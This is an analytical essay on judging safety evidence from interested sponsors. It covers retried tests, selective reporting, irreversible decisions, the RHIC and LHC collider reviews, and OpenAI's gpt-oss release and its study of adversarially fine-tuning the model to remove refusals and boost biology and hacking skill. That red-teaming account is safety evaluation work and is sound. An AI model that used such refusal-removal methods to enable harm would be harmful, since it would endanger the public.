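| A pass on a test that everything passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A failure on its only try | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A developer can get almost the same result by retrying an honest test as by designing a lenient one. Suppose a regulator will approve any system with at most a 5% chance of being unsafe. By the prosecutor's logic, the developer's ideal test would pass every safe system and about 47% of the unsafe ones. With three tries at the original test, nearly every safe system would pass, and so would 49% of the unsafe ones.

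These figures assume that the attempts are independent. An unsafe model might instead pass because the test doesn't cover its particular danger, and then it would pass every time. Retrying would do less harm in that case, because later attempts would rarely produce a pass that the first had not. But the original 20% would have to include this blind spot, and a developer may not know how large it is.

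The reader would be much better off seeing all three results than reading only "it passed", which is true whether there were one, two or three passes. Three passes would put the risk at only 0.1%, two at about 7%, and one at about 86%.

Unravelling can also help here. If the reader knows there were three attempts and the developer shows only one pass, the reader can assume the other two failed and put the risk at 86%. A developer with three passes will therefore show all three. The reader needs to know only the number of attempts, which the developer could commit to in advance through pre-registration.

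### Findings that hurt the sponsor

A finding that goes against the sponsor's interest usually deserves more weight than one that supports it, because the sponsor would have avoided it if it could. In the example, a failure on a single honest try puts the chance that the system is unsafe at 64%. But suppose a developer that wanted a pass tried three times and admitted that it never got one. About half of unsafe systems would fail three times in a row, compared with one safe system in 8,000, so the chance that this one is unsafe is 99.8%. (If a bug in the test caused all three failures, they should count as only one.)

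The prosecutor's investigation is the extreme case, because he designed it so that no guilty defendant would ever look innocent. When it clears someone, the judge can be certain that the person is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if the interested party has designed the study to serve its own interests as well as possible, and the decision-maker still does what that party least wants, she can be certain that she is right.

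This reasoning assumes that the reader knows what the sponsor wants. But an AI developer may welcome a frightening result, such as a high hacking score that helps it sell security tools. Suppose such a developer runs the test three times and announces any failure. An unsafe system would fail at least once 99.2% of the time, but a safe one would do so 14.3% of the time. Given an announced failure, the chance that the system is unsafe would be 44%. It would be 64% if the developer had run the test only once and the system had failed, and 99.8% if the system had failed all three times.

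A developer's admission that its model is dangerous is most convincing when it costs the developer more than the publicity is worth. An announcement that a model is frighteningly capable is more convincing if the developer delays the release and gives up several months of sales than if it releases the model on schedule the following week. Even then, the reader has to guess how much the developer values its reputation for being ahead.

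### When a biased researcher is still useful

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator benefits from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, and approval cannot be undone. Evidence arrives gradually and in public. At each moment the company can continue the research, apply for approval or give up.

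If the company can make only a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it will stop researching as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to say yes, so the evaluator gains nothing from the research, as in the prosecutor's case. The prosecutor can get the full advantage of a carefully designed investigation just by choosing when to stop an ordinary one. If evidence is free and nobody minds waiting, he can keep gathering it in full view of the judge and stop when the chance of guilt reaches 50%. Starting from 30%, he will get there 60% of the time.

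The evaluator does better if it can refuse to decide and ask for more evidence. It will then set a standard higher than the minimum at which it would be willing to approve. But because the company pays for all the research, a higher standard makes it give up sooner when early results are disappointing, and some good products will never be approved.

The evaluator does best if it can commit to a standard before the research begins. It should choose a somewhat lower standard than it would demand without a commitment, because this keeps the company researching for longer, and both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani see a similar progression in American drug regulation. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, let the FDA ask for more evidence. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let it set standards in advance.

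They conclude that a powerful evaluator is not always best for society. If research is free and delay is harmless, a committed evaluator gets full information and makes no errors. But if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better when the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, because a powerful evaluator ignores the company's costs and profits and rejects too many good products.

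This result counts the company's profits as part of the social benefit, and it assumes that the evaluator bears all the harm from a bad approval. The second assumption poorly fits a decision such as publishing a model's weights, which could harm people who had no say in it. Counting that harm would favour a stricter standard.

Henry and Ottaviani assume that the company publishes its results as they arrive. They note that the outcome would be the same if the company saw the results privately and could prove what it had found, provided the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. Unravelling in the three-try example depended on the same condition, because a reader who knows how much research took place can interpret missing results.

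Selective reporting can even help the reader. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest results from a large batch with the same number of results taken at random. Which set is more informative depends on how the results are distributed.

In the leaderboard example, where errors followed a bell curve, the best of ten scores was too high by an average of 1.54σ (σ is the typical error of one score). This excess is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of only about 0.59σ. A reader who knows that the score is the best of ten can therefore subtract 1.54σ and get a more accurate estimate than one random score would give. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues cite bell-curve errors as a case where selection makes the evidence more accurate if the reader anticipates it. Publishing all ten scores would be even better, because their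 average has a typical error of only 0.32σ.

In general, whether selection helps the reader depends on how true quality affects the reverse hazard rate, f(x)/F(x), where f(x) is the probability density of results at score x and F(x) is the probability of a result no higher than x. Selection always helps if an increase in true quality raises this rate by a larger proportion at high scores than at low ones, and always harms if the proportion is smaller at high scores. For the Gumbel distribution, the proportion is the same at every score, and Sørensen (2017) shows that the reader is then indifferent to selection.

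Extreme errors are rare when errors follow a bell curve. In a 2017 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection can harm the reader when the distribution has thick tails, meaning extreme results are fairly common. For instance, if a faulty grading program occasionally gives a model a score that is far too high, the highest of ten scores will often be one of those errors, and subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

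A reader also has to know how many results the researcher chose from. On a leaderboard, the right correction to a developer's score is zero if the developer entered one variant and about 2σ if it entered 27. A reader who doesn't know how many variants the developer entered has to guess the correction.

Real people may not make such corrections well even when they have the information. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player, the researcher, could manipulate a sample to win approval from another, the evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. The evaluators may not have been sceptical enough, though other mistakes could produce the same pattern.

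## How much stronger must the evidence be when a decision cannot be undone?

The right decision depends on the risk, what people gain if the system turns out to be safe, and what they lose if it doesn't. The losses are usually much larger when nobody can undo the decision.

In the earlier example, where 10% of systems are unsafe, suppose that going ahead gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 20 if it is unsafe, and that holding it back is worth 0. If the developer tried once and the system passed, the chance that it is unsafe is 2.3%, so going ahead is worth 0.977 × 1 − 0.023 × 20, or about +0.52. If the developer took three tries and reported only that the system passed, the chance is 5.1%, and going ahead is worth about −0.08. Selective reporting would therefore lead a decision-maker who assumes there was one try to go ahead when she shouldn't.

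Now suppose somebody would notice the harm early and could stop it, so the loss from an unsafe system is only 2. Going ahead is then worth +0.93 after the honest pass and +0.85 after the three tries. The developer has misled her just as much, but she still makes the right choice.

In general, going ahead is worthwhile if the odds that the system is unsafe are lower than the gain divided by the loss. Those odds start at 1 to 9, and an honest pass is 4.75 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one (0.95 ÷ 0.20). If passes are independent, their ratios multiply, so we can calculate how much evidence each level of loss requires.

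| Loss if unsafe (gain of 1 if safe) | Highest acceptable chance of being unsafe | How many times likelier the evidence must be from a safe system | Honest passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | No evidence needed | 0 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 22 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 222 | 4 |

A pass picked from three tries is only 2.05 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, just short of the 2.2 needed when the loss is 20. In the table, raising the loss a hundredfold, from 20 to 2,000, requires only three more passes, but this holds only if the passes are independent.

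### What waiting is worth

A decision-maker can also wait instead of saying yes or no now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it if she later learns that development would be very valuable, but if she develops it and then learns that the wilderness was worth more, she can't get it back. Waiting therefore has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

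Henry made a similar argument the same year. Economists now call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse the act and has a chance to learn more.

In our example, suppose the decision-maker knows about the three tries and can ask someone else to run one more independent test. The delay reduces the payoff by 0.1, roughly the loss from waiting a year if the system would be useful for ten years. Out of 1,000 systems with this record, about 51 are unsafe and 949 are safe. On average, 10.3 of the unsafe ones and 901 of the safe ones will pass the new test. If she goes ahead only with the systems that pass, she gains 901 and loses 206, or about 0.70 per system, which falls to 0.60 after subtracting the loss from the delay. That is much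 better than going ahead now (−0.08) or never going ahead (0).

When she can't undo the decision, she should wait for the second test even after a single honest pass, because waiting is worth 0.74 and going ahead immediately is worth 0.52. If she can mostly undo it, so that the loss is only 2, she should go ahead at once even after the three tries, because going ahead is worth 0.85 and waiting for the same test is worth 0.78.

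Arrow and Fisher's result depends on the assumption that the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn about a danger only by taking the risk, they learn nothing by waiting. But they may be able to learn from a smaller or more reversible version of the act. For example, a developer can offer a model through an API and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

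### When waiting is the wrong choice

The most obvious argument against waiting is that people go without the benefits in the meantime. If that loss is greater than the value of the information, the decision-maker shouldn't wait. After the single honest pass, the extra test is worth about 0.32, nearly a third of everything the system could gain, so she should go ahead at once if the delay would lose more than that. After the pass from three tries, going ahead at once has a negative value, so even a very large loss from delay doesn't justify it. If waiting would lose more than 0.70, her best choice would be to drop the system.

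If a rival is about to release a system with the same danger, waiting gives up the benefits without preventing the harm. This is a valid reason not to wait, but only if the rival is very likely to cause the same harm. With a 5.1% risk and a loss of 20, waiting for the test is still the better choice unless the chance that a rival will cause that harm regardless is above about 82%. Losing sales or scientific credit to a rival hurts the developer that waited, but it isn't a reason for anyone else to accept the risk. And if two developers each cite the other as the reason for not waiting, both may release systems that neither would have released alone.

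Keeping the status quo can also do irreversible harm. If a drug might cure a fatal disease, deaths during another year of trials are as permanent as any the drug might cause. The OECD notes that the cost of a precautionary policy can also be impossible to recover, for example when the policy requires equipment with only one use. When both acting and waiting can do irreversible harm, the decision-maker has to compare the size of the harms. If deaths during the delay raised the loss from waiting from 0.1 to 0.4, going ahead after the honest pass would be right, because waiting would be worth only 0.44.

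All three arguments depend on estimates of what would be lost by waiting or of what rivals will do, and those estimates often come from the party that wants approval. The estimates need as much scrutiny as the safety tests.

### Four physicists and the Moon

In an extreme case from particle physics, the possible loss was the whole Earth, and the laboratories commissioned the safety reviews of their own machines. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After public concern surged, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the disaster scenarios.

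Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), gives their affiliations as MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. None of them worked for Brookhaven, but the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, partly funded the research of all four. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar experiments.

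The scenario Busza and colleagues took most seriously involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt every step. Strange matter probably isn't stable, small lumps of it would be even less stable, hot collisions are unlikely to produce them, and their charge would almost certainly be positive, which would make them harmless.

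They also cited the Moon, where cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei over about five billion years. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

The comparison isn't exact, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed. A strangelet made that way might break up inside the Moon before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so their products can be nearly at rest. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the Moon's survival sets no useful limit, so the physicists turned to a calculation by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would be slow enough to survive, end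 up in stars and make them explode. Astronomers see far too few exploding stars for this to be happening often.

### Is a tiny probability small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued that the limits these arguments put on the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth were too weak, though he didn't claim that its destruction was likely. He multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's main limit, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit he took from Busza and colleagues' revised calculations, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

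He also compared the limits with existing policy. British rules for nuclear waste did not accept a yearly risk above about one in a million of killing around five people. For an event that would kill six billion people, the same standard requires a yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁵, and lower still if future generations are counted.

The first version of the Brookhaven review made a worse mistake when it described some of its limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although by Kent's calculation one of them allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent later suggested how this might have happened. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the assumptions behind that limit implied that about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed and survived on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, only about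 one should have formed and survived there, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping destruction. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a small one.

Busza and colleagues revised the paper after Kent's criticism. They removed the reassuring language, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and based their case on the theoretical arguments. Kent accepted this as an adequate scientific response. He had already acknowledged in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that the flaws he found in the cosmic-ray limits did not affect the theoretical arguments. He was less happy with Brookhaven, which as far as he knew hadn't sought fresh authorisation on the revised case. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

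Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, replied more bluntly that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the global population. He would have had a point if Kent had treated 120 as a prediction, but Kent himself said that a limit is only an upper bound and that the true risk might be zero. If a limit is supposed to reassure people without help from theory, it's fair to ask whether they would accept a risk of that size.

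Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. CERN helped to fund his work, so in this case a sponsor paid for criticism that must have been unwelcome.

### Dense stars

CERN later faced the same question about a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management commissioned a review from a panel of outside experts in 2003 and an update from the LHC Safety Assessment Group in 2008. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors. Four worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, was at an institute in Moscow.

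They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. For strangelets, they could now use data from RHIC, which supported a model in which the collision is like a furnace. They compared finding a strangelet in a collision to finding an ice cube in a furnace.

The main worry by then was microscopic black holes. The group's answer had several layers:

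- Most theories predict that the LHC can't make black holes at all. If it could, they should disintegrate almost immediately, partly through a process called Hawking radiation, though nobody has observed it directly.
- If they were somehow stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both are still here.
- If they were stable and neutral, the ones made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while the LHC's could stay behind. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, which would then destroy them quickly if they could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. Astronomers see such stars that have lasted far too long for that.

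The dense-star argument accounts for the difference between fast and slow products, which had weakened the Moon argument. It comes from a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the safety group's five members.

The president of CERN's Council, which represents its member governments, then asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. Five committee members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined both papers. Their *SPC REPORT ON LSAG DOCUMENTS* endorsed the conclusions in full. It also noted that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders, and that the neutron-star argument relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that scientists had yet to confirm.

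The committee consisted of 20 external scientists, according to CERN (2008), but they advised the laboratory's governing body, and the five who did the detailed work were all physicists. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* records that anonymous referees also reviewed the Giddings and Mangano paper for a journal. Three professional societies of physicists endorsed the group's conclusions. This was far more checking than Brookhaven's review had received before RHIC started. Still, nobody in the process had the job of arguing that the collider was dangerous, and CERN's director general called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction".

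### If the safety argument is mistaken

A calculation of risk is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this qualification can matter more than the calculation. They split the chance of disaster into two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance the reasoning is sound × chance of disaster if it is sound) + (chance the reasoning is flawed × chance of disaster if it is flawed)

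Suppose a safety review puts the risk of disaster at 10⁻⁹. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the published figure, and refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻²⁰ would barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a black-hole risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a figure that low, the remaining risk for a decision-maker to consider is that the reasoning is wrong.

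Serious flaws aren't that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all scrutinised their papers as closely as the top journals do. They count around 30 steps in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz's argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Good physicists have also made large errors in dangerous experiments. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

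The collider reviews had flaws too. Five years after RHIC started, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had been running on a flawed argument. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* also notes that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions that Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, had used to rule out black holes at colliders.

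An interested party's reasoning is probably more likely to be flawed, because people who hope for a particular answer tend to stop looking for errors once they get it. Ord and colleagues mention this bias and add that it also affects protesters who hope to find danger.

They then applied their formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

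This is the weakest step in their case, because a flaw in the safety argument wouldn't by itself make the collider dangerous. The Scientific Policy Committee listed three unlikely conditions for a black hole to threaten the Earth. Extra dimensions of a peculiar kind would have to exist, black holes would have to fail to decay, and they would still have to lose their charge through a process closely related to decay. If each condition had a 1 in 10 chance given the others, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, which is just low enough. But 1,000 deaths is a generous allowance. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten, and the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.0015%. Nobody can estimate such a figure with much confidence, so a decision-maker could reasonably ask for more evidence.

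### Would this stop every experiment?

Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking does not forbid nearly everything, even though any argument might be wrong. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so and consider not dropping it just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Strangelets were different because published physics described how a collider might make them and how they would grow, and no comparable theory described how leaving the collider off would destroy the Earth.

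That answer doesn't fully work, because anyone can invent a mechanism and claim an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, and argues that it has little relevance to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. For risks that are tiny, Kent raised a better objection to his own position. Basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a huge number of lives, and that chance might well be larger than 10⁻¹⁵. A decision-maker who takes remote disasters seriously must also consider remote benefits. This weakens the case for the strictest limits, but it doesn't justify a limit that allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone.

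In practice, the formula is usually a reason to get more evidence before going ahead. Kent thought that further theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly reduced the limits for RHIC. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for arguments that don't share assumptions, and having one team argue for danger while another makes a neutral assessment. They praise the layered argument about black holes because each layer still offers some protection if the one before it fails.

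Repeating the same test doesn't help in this way. Suppose that 1% of the unsafe systems in our example have a danger that the test doesn't cover, so they pass as often as safe ones do. Out of 1,000 systems, that is one such system alongside 900 safe ones, so the chance that a system is unsafe stays above about 0.11% however many times it passes. That is low enough if the loss is 200. If the loss is 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, so the four passes in the table are no longer enough, and more passes of the same test wouldn't be either. The decision-maker needs a different test that covers what the first one missed, preferably designed by different people.

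## What did OpenAI's own tests show before it released model weights?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access if attackers retrained the models to cause harm.

OpenAI was already planning the release when its own staff ran the main study of how dangerous the larger model could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI published the study on the same day as the model card, so most outsiders first saw the evidence too late for it to change the decision.

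The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision to release the weights. It gives only the team's belief that the net new harm from the release is limited. The original wording is more useful because it shows that the study was part of the case for release.

### Training a model to do harm

Wallace and colleagues tested the model by retraining it as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They argued that a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so the rate at which the released version refuses dangerous requests does not capture the real danger. Other developers of open models had mostly reported that refusal rate.

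OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before. OpenAI then trained it further in either biology or hacking and measured its skill in that field. It kept these versions private.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. It then retrained the model using its own best methods, which few attackers could match. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the human experts. A company that only wanted reassurance could have skipped the retraining and reported the refusals.

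Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and hacking. If the retrained model was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open models that anyone could already download. This second comparison showed how much the release would add to what attackers already had.

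| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the rival open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | About equal to all three | Higher |
| Obscure laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Higher than a strong expert, lower than the experts' consensus |
| Finding faults in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 | Lower |
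| Finding faults in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three | Lower |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

The hacking results were weaker. To be cautious, Wallace and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, but the retrained model still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model could break into any of five simulated networks unaided. Extra training barely helped, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker working offline might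 be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

### How much the comparison with o3 proves

The margin in biology was thin. According to METR, which reviewed the study's methods, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used, and fell short only on finding faults in published lab procedures. OpenAI had also recently treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A score close to o3's is therefore reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge that o3 was below the High threshold.

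Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as attacking previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though doing so might have made the model more dangerous. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several points.

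OpenAI also reported an unflattering result. It had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, partly as a safety measure, but this seemed to have made little difference. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

Another limit is that the study estimated what an attacker could do with the training methods and budgets of 2025. The release cannot be undone, so the weights will still be available when better methods exist and the same training costs much less. METR also said that OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish its own version, which an attacker could then use for free.

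### The rivals that nobody retrained

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, because they didn't have the capacity to retrain them all. They also didn't give most of the rivals the same tools. As the team pointed out, leaving the rivals alone underestimates what attackers could already do, so the comparison mostly overstates the risk added by the release, which OpenAI concluded was small. Suppose retrained gpt-oss scores 50 on a test and an untouched rival scores 46. If retraining would have raised the rival to 49, the release gives attackers only one extra point, not four.

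The study also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without web browsing, with the released versions of its rivals. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored about as high or higher. This comparison is fairer, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case, because retraining could improve two models with the same score by different amounts. Better support for OpenAI's claim is that even after retraining, gpt-oss was usually only slightly ahead of rivals that had not been retrained.

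The models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss also changed during the study. At first it mainly used DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained model. OpenAI was right to add them, since attackers could download them. But the comparison that most favoured a release was OpenAI's own, and it came after SecureBio had produced a less favourable one.

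Wallace and colleagues recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk, because small increases can add up over a series of releases. For gpt-oss, that means asking whether the model was below High, the question outside reviewers found hardest to check.

### What METR was allowed to review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an academic who studies AI hacking, to review its methods before the release. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the team. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, so the reviewers were commenting on a method that OpenAI had not yet applied to gpt-oss.

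OpenAI also set the scope. METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A three-month trial of novices working in a laboratory with a chatbot would have been out of scope, however informative. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

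METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR counted eight, probably because it classed one of the six urgent items as only partly addressed. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers.

The review improved the study. METR had asked for more checks on the test of faults in published lab procedures because o3's status depended heavily on it. An earlier version of that test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty procedures, which should have made the model look more dangerous if it had any hidden ability there. The correction lowered the scores and the extra training could have raised them, as one would expect if the reviewers wanted an accurate answer.

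OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers the models couldn't have found online. Another recommendation was to stop using the older test as part of the threshold, on the grounds that it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test measured something the others didn't. If OpenAI had dropped it without adding a new one, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining biology test. On the new test, both o3 and gpt-oss scored below a strong expert, so the case for calling them below High no longer depended on a single test.

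METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove one passage, which compared the published study with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, which is a common rule. But the passage was part of METR's discussion of whether OpenAI had made its thresholds clear, the point on which METR remained dissatisfied.

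### The thresholds that OpenAI kept private

METR urgently recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for calling a model High and justify them. This was the only urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully carry out. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

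OpenAI's model card covers five biology tests and gives human scores for comparison on most of them, but the kind of human score varies. On a test of obscure laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On a virology test, the card gives the average human score, and every model beat it. On a test of unpublished lab procedures, the card gives the 80th-percentile score again, and every model fell below it.

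If we use the lower human score where a test has two, retrained gpt-oss beat the human baseline on three tests (threat questions, laboratory knowledge and virology) and fell below it on the two about faulty procedures. The model was therefore High if that means beating the baseline on most tests, but below High if it means beating the baseline on all of them. Both rules sound reasonable, and someone who had already seen the scores could defend either.

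OpenAI may well have chosen a sensible rule before it saw any results. But outsiders can't check a private pre-registration, so it does little to reassure people who don't already trust the company. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them. OpenAI could have done this without revealing anything about how to build a weapon, since a threshold can be as simple as a required score on a named test.

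A model classified as High needs adequate safeguards before release, and few safeguards still work once an attacker has the weights. A High classification would therefore probably have ruled out the release, so OpenAI had a strong reason to prefer a lower one.

### What outsiders have learned since

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He thought the tests showed fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous in biology than other open models, but he did not think they ruled out that it met the High threshold. He estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have met that threshold, and a 35% chance for o3.

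Greenblatt considered the choice of outside reviewers reasonable, but noted that their view of OpenAI's overall interpretation was unclear. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still tentatively supported it, because he believed it would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety researchers. He too had some stake in the release, because Redwood expected to benefit from the model in its own research.

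Others in the same discussion thought the risk was lower. One commenter reported that on unusual or private tests, gpt-oss did worse than o4-mini and the largest Qwen models, and sometimes worse than much smaller models. They concluded that OpenAI had trained it to do well on standard benchmarks and that it posed almost no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible, but replied that rival open models probably had the same problem. If so, gpt-oss's estimated absolute danger is lower, but its danger relative to those models doesn't change much.

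Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, pointed out that growing a dangerous organism takes manual skills that are hard to write down, such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample. Written tests measure only some of what an attacker would need, so a model could beat experts on all five tests and still give a novice little practical help.

These comments fit OpenAI's claim that the release added little to what was already available, but they rest on judgment and general ability tests rather than a repeat of the study. The most direct check would be for another group to retrain gpt-oss and competing models in the same way and compare them, which would take specialist data and possibly millions of dollars of computing.

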